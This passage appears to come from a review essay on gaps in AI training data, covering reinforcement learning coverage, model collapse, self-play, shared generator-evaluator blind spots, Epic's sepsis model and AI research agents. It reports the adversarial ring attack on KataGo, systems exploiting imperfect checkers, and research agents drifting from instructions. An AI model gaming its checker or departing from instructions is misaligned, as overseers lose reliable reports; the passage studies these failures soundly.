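To test this explanation, they fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 worked games in which another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showed these habits. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning. It did equally well when all the worked games ended in wrong answers, so it wasn't just copying correct solutions. When the examples contained only blank or filler reasoning, Llama's score stayed at 30% to 35%, so longer answers don't explain the improvement.

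These habits were uncommon even in web pages about mathematics, probably because people publish finished solutions and leave out their false starts. The staff of the imaginary laboratory likewise wrote down few of their failures.

Gandhi and colleagues selected mathematical pages that showed the habits and had a model rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers. They made a second set of the same size from pages that showed few of the habits. Continued pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the first set was enough for Llama to match Qwen after reinforcement learning, while the second set helped little. Since both sets contained rewritten mathematics, extra training on mathematics can't explain the difference.

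The experiment is good evidence that missing habits held Llama back in this game. When the researchers taught Llama all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but reduced the other two. The experiment is weaker evidence about other tasks, because Gandhi and colleagues expect useful habits to vary between tasks such as programming and creative writing.

### Filling the gap before reinforcement learning

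The combined examples of F and G and the rewritten mathematical pages both gave models something that reinforcement learning could then strengthen. Mid-training can do the same on a larger scale. Zhang and colleagues took a model that had learned problems of up to 10 operations and compared ways of using a fixed amount of computing to train it further: mid-training on worked solutions to problems of 11 to 14 operations, reinforcement learning on problems of the same difficulty, or a mixture of the two.

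For new problems of 11 to 14 operations, mostly mid-training followed by a little reinforcement learning gave the best first attempts. For problems of 15 to 20 operations, less mid-training followed by using most of the computing for reinforcement learning worked better. Combining the two beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on these hardest problems. Worked solutions give a model far more information than a verdict of right or wrong, which may be why even a modest amount of them helps.

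The two kinds of training can be combined. Song and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model to solve reasoning puzzles, mixing worked solutions into the last part of pretraining and all of reinforcement learning. With the same total computing, this produced higher accuracy and pass@16 than using each kind of data in its own stage.

Whether the added material shows skills in combination also matters. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning on separate skills may not prepare a model for tasks that combine them, while practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills. For example, an AI agent may know how to search a database and how to update a calendar but fail to use the search results to decide what to put in the calendar.

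Developers can also reward partial progress. In another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, 80% of the reward depended on correct intermediate steps and 20% on the final answer. Including the steps raised first-attempt accuracy on the hardest problems by 4% to 5%. In principle, such a reward can teach a model that never completes a solution, but it requires a checker that recognises correct steps. Checking steps is easy for generated arithmetic and much harder for, say, a research project.

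All these repairs require the developer to know roughly what is missing. Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing problems that the model fails on its first try but solves within many attempts, and updating the selection as the model improves. This finds problems the model is ready to learn from, but doesn't explain why it never solves the others.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

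Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that current reinforcement learning mainly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. The trained models did better than the original ones when each had one or a few attempts at a problem, but the original models often caught up when both had many. The original models could also have written the reasoning that the trained models used. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, could add new patterns of reasoning.

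Yue and colleagues found that the range of problems a model can solve often narrows as reinforcement learning continues. Suppose the original model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while the trained model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 60% and the original about 5%. With 128 attempts, the original model solves nearly all the problems, while the trained model still solves 60%.

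In other experiments, reinforcement learning seems to have given models new abilities. Qu describes work by Yuan and colleagues (2025), who taught models the functions *f* and *g* but never the combination *f*(*g*(*x*)). The models then learned the combination through reinforcement learning and could apply what they had learned to new cases. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) applied reinforcement learning to a 1-billion-parameter model at different points during pretraining. According to Qu, this raised both first-attempt accuracy and the share of problems the model solved when given many attempts. When the model was first fine-tuned on worked solutions, reinforcement learning mostly sharpened its existing abilities.

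Solution coverage explains much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues tested models on mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers well. If a model already solves most problems within 128 attempts, pass@128 has little room to rise, and the visible gains will be in first attempts. Zhang and colleagues saw this on problems of up to 10 operations. When coverage is low but above zero, reinforcement learning can turn very rare successes into common ones, which look like a new ability on a test with a limited number of attempts. When coverage is effectively zero, reinforcement learning doesn't help. Of the nine models in Qu's experiment that began with no successes on the test problems, eight gained nothing. The exception was Gemma, which had solved a few of the training problems.

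Part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as a new ability. A model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts would need about 69,000 attempts for an even chance of solving a problem. Raising its success rate to one in two only changes the probability of something the model could already write, but anyone using the model would call it a new ability. Which description looks right depends on the number of attempts in the test. With enough attempts, a model may also reach correct answers by luck, so a high pass@*k* is good evidence of coverage only if someone has checked the reasoning too.

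Coverage doesn't fully explain these results. Qu's experiment followed Yuan and colleagues' design, but two of the three models that knew both operations learned nothing. The difference in results would make sense if Yuan and colleagues' models, like Gemma, occasionally combined the functions by chance before reinforcement learning, but this is only a guess. *Select and Improve* also describes its results as in tension with those of Yuan and colleagues. Coverage doesn't explain why Qwen and Llama improved so differently at Countdown when both started with low scores, unless Qwen's early successes were more useful.

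Results also depend on what the model practises. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills produced high scores on those skills, often above 69%, but little improvement on problems that combined them. Scores on problems that needed a different strategy stayed near zero. The training included no combined problems, so these results show that separately trained skills seldom combine without such practice, but leave open whether the practice would have helped.

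Most of this evidence comes from models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters, working on problems where the researchers knew every necessary skill and could check every answer. Commercial models are far larger and learn from much more varied text, so they may have at least slight coverage of many tasks that these small models could never begin. The skills required for a real task are also harder to identify, and a programmer or scientist may be able to reach the same result in several ways, some of which may not require the missing skill.

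A larger training budget also makes it possible to learn from rarer successes. If a model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, a developer who runs 128,000 attempts can expect about one success, while a developer who runs 12.8 million can expect 128. Low coverage that stops a small study may therefore only make training more expensive for a large company. But if the model's chance of success is one in a trillion because its training data left out something essential, even 12.8 million attempts would almost certainly produce no successes, and the developer would have to supply what is missing.

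## Training on a system's own outputs

Developers can have a model write missing training data. But if each new model learns only from the previous one's text, rare content disappears first, and eventually the quality of the rest declines too. Researchers call this model collapse.

### How rare items disappear

Suppose one sentence in 1,000 in a large collection mentions a rare disease, and a model learns from a random sample of 1,000 sentences. As with the rare technique in the previous section, the sample has about a 37% chance of leaving out the disease. If it does, a model that copies the frequencies in its sample exactly will never mention the disease, and neither will any later model that learns only from its output.

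Even if the disease appears in the first sample, it can drop out of the next one. When each model writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor, the chance that the disease has disappeared is about 73% by the fifth sample and 84% by the tenth. A disease ten times as common will almost certainly appear in the first sample, but still has about an 18% chance of disappearing by the tenth.

Larger samples slow this loss but don't stop it. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that if every sample is the same size, such a chain of models always ends up repeating a single item. The probability that a particular item is the one left equals its original frequency, so the rare disease has a 99.9% chance of eventually being lost.

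A real language model doesn't copy frequencies exactly. It may produce a sentence that was not in its training sample, which could in principle restore lost information. But it also makes errors, and the next model learns them as if they were facts.

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small, older model. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it continue each 64-token passage with another 64 tokens, fine-tuned the next model on these continuations, and repeated this for several generations. They measured perplexity, which indicates how badly a model predicts text. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. A perplexity of 34 is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.

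Later generations trained without any original text lost "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which probably means a rise of that size above 34. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in every generation, performance declined only slightly. The generated text became more predictable overall, but it also began to include passages the first model would never have written. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote a muddled account of church architecture, while the ninth generation wrote about black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed and red-tailed jackrabbits.

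The set-up probably sped up the loss, because the models generated text by searching for the most probable continuations, which leaves out rare wording even when a model has learned it.

### Keeping the original data

Developers usually keep their old data when they generate new data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested both replacing the data in each generation and adding the new data to the existing data. They trained small language models from scratch on short children's stories, then had each model write as many stories as the original collection contained. The table shows prediction error on stories from the original collection (lower is better).

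| Model | First generation | Fourth, data replaced | Fourth, all data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 2.72 | 1.94 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 2.52 | 1.76 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

Keeping all the data also gave the later models more to train on. To check whether this explained the difference, the researchers replaced the data with an equally large collection of purely synthetic stories. The 9-million-parameter model's error still rose, to 2.18, so the original stories mattered, not just the amount of text. How the models chose words also mattered. When they strongly favoured the most likely ones, replacing the data raised the error to 5.82 by the fourth generation.

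GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" stories, so the experiment doesn't show that only human writing can prevent collapse. The stories are also simple and contain few rare facts to lose.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also analysed a simple case in which each model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If new data replace old, the expected error after *n* generations is *n* times the first model's error. If all the data stay, it is the first model's error multiplied by

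1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/*n*²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Each new batch is a smaller share of the growing collection, so its errors count for less. After 100 generations, the error is 100 times the original if data are replaced and about 1.63 times if everything is kept. If a purely synthetic collection grows at the same rate, the error is about 5.2 times the original and keeps rising slowly.

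The results for images were less reassuring. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models on photographs of faces and kept all the data, error rose slowly, and the generated faces still varied in major features such as gender. But the models stopped generating faces with glasses or accessories.

Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition, and *Position* (2025) finds eight in the research literature. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a method avoids collapse if the error stays bounded. Under another definition, which *Context Collapse* (2026) lists as "coverage collapse", a model has collapsed if synthetic data leave it able to handle only common cases. The second definition matters more for missing information, because average error can stay acceptable while rare cases, such as the glasses, disappear.

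### Conditions for using synthetic data safely

Recent papers agree that training data must include some real data, but they differ on how much. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and cites a proof that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. The paper also warns that even a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse.

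These statements are compatible if they define collapse differently. Suppose 1% of a collection is synthetic and consistently wrong about something. A collection 100 times as large, with the same proportion of synthetic data, will be wrong in the same way. Beyond a certain point, adding more data then stops helping. Some researchers count this as collapse, although the remaining error may be small and need not grow from one generation to the next.

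Keeping the original data prevents losses but doesn't fill gaps. In the disease example, a collection that mentions the disease once will always contain that mention, but the 37% of samples that missed it will still lack it. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) reports that accumulating data cannot improve performance over successive rounds. The lower errors in the children's stories experiment probably came from longer training, since one pass through a larger collection takes more training steps.

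Fresh real data can add what the original sample missed, and choosing training data carefully may also help. In one experiment, *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) pooled 32,768 original images, 10,000 synthetic ones and 10,000 new real ones. A model trained on 40,000 images selected from this pool by entropy, a measure of variety, did far better than one trained on 40,000 picked at random, and also beat the model trained on the original images alone. But 81% of the pool was real, so the selection could have left out all the synthetic images. The result is therefore weaker evidence for cases where real images are scarce.

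Variety among the sources also seems to matter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), citing a 2025 study by Schaffelder and Gatt, reports that training on text from a few synthetic sources makes a model more fragile than training on text from many. A rare item is less likely to be missing from the output of two models than from the output of one, although models trained on similar web text will share many gaps.

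*ForTIFAI* (2025) describes another approach, in which training skips tokens the model already predicts with high confidence, because these are more likely to come from machine-written text. Models trained this way tolerated more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse began. The method only delays collapse, but that may be enough for a developer who regularly adds real data.

Checking synthetic data before training on it is the most promising remedy where a good check exists. *From Collapse to Improvement* notes that nobody has thoroughly evaluated how well filtering prevents collapse. Even a filter that removes wrong answers can't restore a subject the model has stopped writing about.

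### The argument that closed loops must stall

In *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, a paper from January 2026, Zenil (2026) makes a stronger claim. He argues that a model which increasingly trains on its own output cannot keep improving, and must eventually get worse, unless something outside it supplies a source of truth. His proofs rely on four premises:

- The model learns by matching the distribution of its training data.
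- Each round's data mix real examples with the latest model's output, and the share of real examples falls towards zero.
- Each round has a limited number of examples.
- The synthetic examples come straight from the model, without anyone selecting the good ones.

From these, Zenil derives two kinds of decline. The model's output becomes less varied because each sample misses some rare items. Its averages also drift from the true ones because small errors accumulate and too few real examples remain to correct them. In his equations, an idealised model with unlimited capacity improves instead if the share of real data stays constant and above zero. With 10% real data in each round, about 12% of the model's initial distortion remains after 20 rounds.

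He also uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If a new model depends on the world only through the old model, it can't contain more information about the world than the old one. Similarly, someone who translates a translation can't recover a sentence that the first translator left out.

The second premise, that the share of real data vanishes, does not by itself imply a decline. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept all their data, the share of original data also fell towards zero, reaching 1% by the hundredth generation, but the error in their mathematical example stayed bounded. In Zenil's equations, the rest of the data comes only from the latest model, whereas the accumulated collection also includes the output of all earlier models. Keeping old data adds no new information, however, so it can keep the system from getting worse but not from stalling.

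A system can also become more capable without gaining information in this sense. The product of two large primes contains all the information needed to find them, but finding them may take a great deal of computation. In the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues described earlier, models drew better conclusions after training on inferences that a model had written out from the same training text. Although the theorem rules out recovering an unknown birthday this way, a system can still work out the consequences of known facts.

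The fourth premise matters most. Suppose a model solves a kind of problem 10% of the time and writes 1,000 solutions. If the next model trains on all of them, it will also be right about 10% of the time. But if a reliable checker keeps only the 100 correct solutions, the next model may be right far more often. The checker adds information about which solutions are correct, so the new model no longer depends on the old one alone, and the theorem doesn't apply. This works only if the old model sometimes produces correct solutions.

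Zenil accepts this exception, saying his results don't cover systems whose "ground truth" is encoded in a formal environment that a computer can execute. He argues that no perfect checker exists for language, reasoning in general or the physical world, and that a system with an imperfect checker will learn to exploit the checker's mistakes. That is a real danger, but his theorems don't model an imperfect checker, so they don't show how far a system could improve before those mistakes stopped it.

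Most research on self-improvement doesn't assume a completely closed system. Yang and colleagues use a definition that allows separate checkers and teacher models. Under that definition, a program that tests its own code with a compiler would count as improving itself, even though the compiler is an outside source of correctness.

### What self-play shows

In self-play, a system practises against copies of itself. Go is the best-known example, and its rules provide the kind of check that Zenil exempts. They determine which moves are legal and who has won, so every game ends with a correct result that doesn't depend on either player's judgment.

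In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and learned only from games against itself, then beat that version of AlphaGo 100–0. Its more general successor, AlphaZero, also learned without human games and won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero. Knowing the rules and practicing through self-play were therefore enough for a system to play well beyond the human level.

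This shows that a system can improve beyond its training data by generating its own, but it is consistent with Zenil's conclusion because the rules came from outside the system. Recent language-model systems use a similar method. Chen and colleagues describe Absolute Zero and R-Zero, in which a model poses problems for itself and learns by solving them, with no problems written by people. They report that this self-play works remarkably well where a program can check the answers. However, these systems start from a model already trained on a great deal of human text, so they depend more on human data than AlphaZero did.

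A correct check also doesn't guarantee that the system will meet every situation it needs to learn from. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly through self-play. Their attacker eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, yet human amateurs could beat the attacker. The attacker won by letting KataGo build a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring.

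People could also learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without computer help during play. Other strong Go programs had the same weakness.

The likely explanation is that such rings rarely arose when KataGo played itself, because neither copy had a reason to aim for one. The positions a program learns from depend on the moves it chooses, so the missing positions are not missing at random. Another million games between players with the same habits would probably contain few of them. The rules would have scored a game with such a ring correctly, but KataGo could learn from that score only if the game was played.

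KataGo's developers later added positions of this kind to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but new attackers trained against them beat all of them. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring.

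Despite this weakness, self-play made KataGo strong enough to beat any human who plays ordinary Go, and ordinary opponents seldom set out to build these positions. The weakness matters more when somebody is looking for it, or when a system moves from training to a setting with situations its own play avoided.

Training may become unstable even when the system's outputs are checked correctly. Chen and colleagues describe experiments by Lin in which models learning to program from reliable pass-or-fail rewards improved and then got much worse within a single run, sometimes scoring close to zero. Two standard techniques for limiting changes to the model didn't prevent this. Chen and colleagues also report that models that invent their own practice problems tend to settle on a narrow range of problems that earn rewards, which leaves the solver with less and less to learn.

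### When generator and evaluator share blind spots

Many tasks lack fixed rules for judging the result, as Go has, so a model may have to judge its own work. A programmer who thinks "from 1 to 10" excludes 10 may write code with that error and then write tests that expect the same wrong result, so the code passes every test. Chen and colleagues describe the same problem in models that write both programs and tests.

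Selection then makes the shared error more common. Suppose that, out of 1,000 solutions, 100 are correct, 50 contain the same mistake, which the judge never notices, and 850 contain other mistakes, which it always rejects. If the next model trains on the 150 accepted solutions and reproduces their proportions, its share of correct solutions rises from 10% to 67%, but the share with the unnoticed mistake also rises, from 5% to 33%. Further rounds with the same judge will change neither figure, because the judge now accepts every solution.

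If the judge instead let mistakes through at random, repeated selection would gradually reduce all of them. Whether the judge is wrong about the same things as the model that produces the answers therefore matters more than how often it is wrong.

Chen and colleagues call the first case a self-confirming loop, and expect it when the generator and evaluator share parameters. They cite work by Tan and colleagues in which rewards based on a model's confidence were too generous to confident mistakes, so training strengthened those mistakes. In another case, models that interpret images earned rewards for consistent answers, which they could give by relying on what is usually true and making little use of the image.

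Asking the model to reconsider doesn't solve this. In the Mirror Loop study, which Chen and colleagues summarise, models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds without outside feedback. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they had already written. A single outside check in the third round led them to make substantive changes again. This suggests that even occasional outside information can be useful, though more change isn't necessarily improvement.

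Chen and colleagues rank proof checkers as the most reliable checks, followed by running code and tests, trained judges, and a model's own confidence. They find that self-improvement tends to be stronger where the check is more reliable, though they describe this as a pattern in the research and not a measured law. Even highly ranked checks can be incomplete, since a program may pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody thought to include.

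Some models do improve by training on their own outputs without an outside check. In one method that Chen and colleagues describe, a model became better at programming after training on its own sampled code, with no test of whether the code worked. In another, models improved at mathematics, science and programming by filtering their own solutions, each of which they were prompted to verify. These gains may come from making the model more consistent at what it could already do some of the time, and nobody yet knows their limit.

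Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, treat unreliable self-checking and model collapse as separate obstacles. Even a model that could judge its own answers perfectly would lose rare content if it trained only on its own samples, a problem that real data help with. Unreliable self-checking calls for an independent check, because a model with all the original data could still approve its own mistakes. A developer may therefore need both. Chen and colleagues conclude that no practical system has to run without any outside information, but that nobody has established how little is enough.

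## Systems observed in use: hospitals, medical advice and AI research

In experiments, researchers decide what to leave out, so they know what a system lacks. In hospitals and research laboratories, the gaps come instead from the habits of the people who keep the records, and a mistake can harm a patient or waste months of work. Studies of systems in use therefore show whether gaps matter in practice, but they rarely isolate the cause of a failure, because a system may lack both data and skill, and the people around it change their behaviour in response to it.

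### A warning system for sepsis

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. About a third of patients who die in US hospitals have it, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software serves about half of US patients, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

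One way to judge such a model is by how often it gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. Random guessing would score 50%, and Epic reported 76% to 83% for its model. In a study published in 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested the model on close to 40,000 of their own hospital stays and got 63%, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only about 12% of those alerts were followed by sepsis.

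Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blames the training data. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and took the start of sepsis to be the moment a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that doctors had recognised, at the time they recognised it. But doctors miss some cases, and those patients are wrongly labelled in the training data as never having had sepsis, rather than left unlabelled.

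That explanation is plausible, but the study can't show how much of the drop it accounts for. The Michigan researchers used different patients and a different definition of sepsis, and they excluded alerts that came after a doctor had acted. Singh himself says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) looked more closely at timing, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal definition of sepsis. The researchers scored the model three times, counting fewer of its predictions each time.

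| Predictions counted | Ranked correctly | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 87% | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition | 62% | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any of the doctors' orders | 47% | 20% | 5% |

The sepsis detection model did no better than chance before doctors suspected sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, who led the work, says she suspects that some of the model's inputs encode the clinicians' own suspicion. For example, an order for antibiotics is a strong sign of sepsis, but a doctor who has just ordered them doesn't need the warning.

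The fall may have other causes. The record contains less information early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. Each patient's result was also their highest score up to the cut-off, so a patient whose doctor acts after two hours has only that time to reach a high score, while a patient who never needs an order has the whole stay. This may help explain a result slightly below 50%. Kamran and colleagues planned further comparisons to allow for the amount of data, such as grouping patients by the number of orders in their records, but their overall interpretation was still that the model depended on signs of treatment.

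Epic replied, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that other organisations had used the same model in different workflows and published positive effects on patients. Both claims can be true, because an alert that gives one doctor no new information may still prompt a colleague who hasn't read the chart.

### The revised model and the missing blood count

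Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared both versions on 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits in four US health systems. The new version ranked patients correctly 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the health system, compared with 65% to 84% for the old one. When the researchers counted only predictions made before a doctor's first relevant order, the new version still ranked patients correctly 80% to 90% of the time.

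The patient records contained useful warning signs before any doctor acted, and a better model could use them, so incomplete records do not fully explain the old model's failure. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that the new version's inputs include medicines and procedures. The new version may therefore still make some use of the doctors' behaviour, but it evidently depends on that behaviour much less than the old model did.

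False alarms remain common. When the alert threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

During a patient's first hour, the new model's predictions are too unreliable to use unless the record includes a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and discarded predictions made without one, so they had to exclude every patient who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count. Hospitals differ in how quickly they can draw and process blood, and the excluded patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory Healthcare in Georgia and 30% at the University of Michigan.

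The exclusions make the model look better than a count of every patient would. If it catches 60% of the remaining 70% of cases at Michigan, it catches only 42% of all sepsis cases there. At Emory the figure would be about 54%. Withholding an unreliable score is sensible, much like abstaining from a mathematics problem that lacks a premise, but the excluded patients still have sepsis. An earlier warning would also have had little time to help them, because they met the definition within an hour of arriving.

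### Cases that no record contains

Hospital records can't show how many sepsis cases everyone missed. Wong and colleagues used a standard definition that counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if a doctor orders a culture and gives antibiotics. Patients with sepsis who did not get both were therefore counted as not having it.

Suppose 1,000 patients have sepsis and doctors treat 900 of them. If the model flags 60% of the treated patients, it has found 540. It may have flagged none of the other 100, or all of them, so the true share lies between 54% and 64%. A warning would have mattered most for the 100 untreated patients, and the study can't show whether the model finds them, even though the overall range is narrow. In practice, nobody knows how many untreated patients there are.

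Using the model can also change the data that researchers later use to judge it. An alert may lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics. Those orders help the patient meet the definition of sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They found similar sepsis rates before and after the new model's introduction, and the hospitals had already been using the old model's alerts, so the effect was probably small.

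The recorded time of sepsis onset may also be wrong in a way that matters. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a study in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7 hours before the patient met the formal definition of sepsis. A model may therefore predict the formal onset accurately and still give its warning after a good doctor would have started treatment. The average comes from only eight cases, so it may not hold for sepsis in general, and clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner when reading a case on paper than they would on a busy ward.

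### When a missing test is informative

Doctors' suspicions misled the sepsis model, but they can also be useful evidence. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) examined the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to see how well 272 laboratory tests predicted three-year survival. They separated each test's result from the circumstances in which a doctor ordered it, such as the hour, the day of the week, and the time since the previous test.

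For 233 of the 272 tests, merely having the test was associated with survival after allowing for age, sex and race. For most of these tests, patients who had the test were more likely to die, which makes sense because doctors test people they are worried about. For 22 tests, patients who had the test were more likely to survive. These included cholesterol tests, which doctors usually order at routine check-ups.

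The timing of a test was often more informative than its result. The table shows three-year survival for patients who had a white blood cell count. In each row, the patients with normal results were tested at a time that suggests a doctor was worried.

| Normal result | Abnormally low result | Abnormally high result |
|---|---|---|
| 85.4% (tested at 4 a.m.) | 93.0% (4 p.m.) | 91.4% (4 p.m.) |
| 87.8% (tested on a Sunday) | 87.4% (Wednesday) | 88.8% (Wednesday) |
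| 78.9% (tested again within a day) | 97.4% (after a year or more) | 95.3% (after a year or more) |

A normal blood count at 4 a.m. was a worse sign than an abnormal one at 4 p.m., because doctors seldom draw blood at night from a patient who seems well. Whether the patient was staying in hospital explained only part of this difference. For 174 tests, the timing or the result improved predictions of survival based on age, sex and race. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of those tests.

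The laboratory results are still useful. For tests with two consecutive readings, using both the results and their timing usually worked better than using either alone. Agniel and colleagues also compared each test's result only with its own timing, so the study doesn't show whether timing would be more informative than all of a patient's results taken together. The records are about twenty years old, but *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, a more recent study of cancer patients, describes the same tendency to test sicker patients more often and to order tests when a problem is suspected.

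Tests in medical records are missing not at random, which usually makes inference harder. But the pattern of missing tests also contains information that the rest of the record leaves out. A doctor may notice that a patient looks grey and confused, write nothing down, and order four tests. A system that uses the orders can infer part of what the doctor saw.

The value of this evidence depends on what the system is for. A system that estimates how many beds a hospital will need next week can use information from doctors' behaviour and from patients' blood equally well. But a system meant to notice what doctors have overlooked can't rely on doctors' behaviour to reveal it. The pattern also depends on hospital routine. If a hospital started to draw blood from every patient at 4 a.m., a test at that hour would no longer be a bad sign, and a model trained on the old records would give false alarms.

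### Medical advice when the user leaves things out

Hospital staff and machines fill in a patient's record, but someone who asks a chatbot about a headache has to decide what to mention. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised study at Oxford with 1,298 members of the public. Each participant read a doctor-written description of a medical situation, then had to name a condition that might explain it and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a GP. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

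Given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 35% of the time, which was no better than the control group. The difference was smaller for deciding what to do, which the models alone did correctly 56% of the time and people using them less than 45% of the time.

Omitted information explains some of this. In about half of a small sample of conversations, the person's first message gave only part of the relevant information. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, mentioned severe stomach pain after a takeaway but not where the pain was. The model suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as their answer.

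But missing information can't explain the whole difference. In about two thirds of the conversations with GPT-4o, the model mentioned a relevant condition. So roughly half of the fall, from 95% to about 66%, came from conversations in which the model never named one. The rest came from conversations in which it did, but the person failed to pick it out or didn't believe it. Users weren't solely responsible for the first half either, since the models sometimes misinterpreted what people had told them and could have asked more questions.

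The participants were acting out someone else's illness with a complete description in front of them. Real patients know where it hurts, but nobody has told them which details matter, and they may be frightened, so it isn't clear which group would leave out more. The models also date from 2024. Training can make a model much more likely to ask for missing information, as it did with mathematics problems, but a patient may not know the answer or see why the question matters.

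### AI research with a fixed goal

AI systems that do AI research also face unintended gaps in information, though much depends on the task. Some tasks specify everything in advance. Anthropic describes a benchmark in which a system receives the code and data behind a published paper and must rerun the work and confirm the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. Anthropic also reports that the speedup its models achieved on code that trains a small language model rose from about 3 times to 52 times.

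Both tasks provide almost all the relevant information. The system has the code and a definition of success, and it can run a change to see whether it worked. If it can't predict which of two changes is faster, it can try both within minutes. The results are therefore good evidence of engineering ability, but weak evidence of how a system performs when it can't measure something the task depends on.

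### AI research with an open question

Open-ended research has no such measurement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) obtained the research questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing for experiments and full web access. The papers' authors then reviewed the results.

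The agents did all the engineering without help. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around the model, failed in much the same way.

Kirgis and colleagues name five causes: poor judgment about what counts as publishable research, unimaginative responses to design flaws, failure to abandon dead ends, poor awareness of time and money, and drifting from instructions. They don't list missing information. The agents lacked the original papers' findings, but so did the human researchers when they began.

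In several respects the agents had the information they needed but didn't use it well. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the original authors, but the agents rejected these ideas after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both had more than half of their budget for model use left at the end. Repeated AI-written reviews of their drafts raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

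The AI reviews listed the fatal flaws among many trivial ones, so an agent still had to work out which mattered. The reviews therefore don't show that the agents already had the knowledge they needed and lacked only the judgment to act on it. Both papers were bad, so we can't tell from the study whether the AI reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper.

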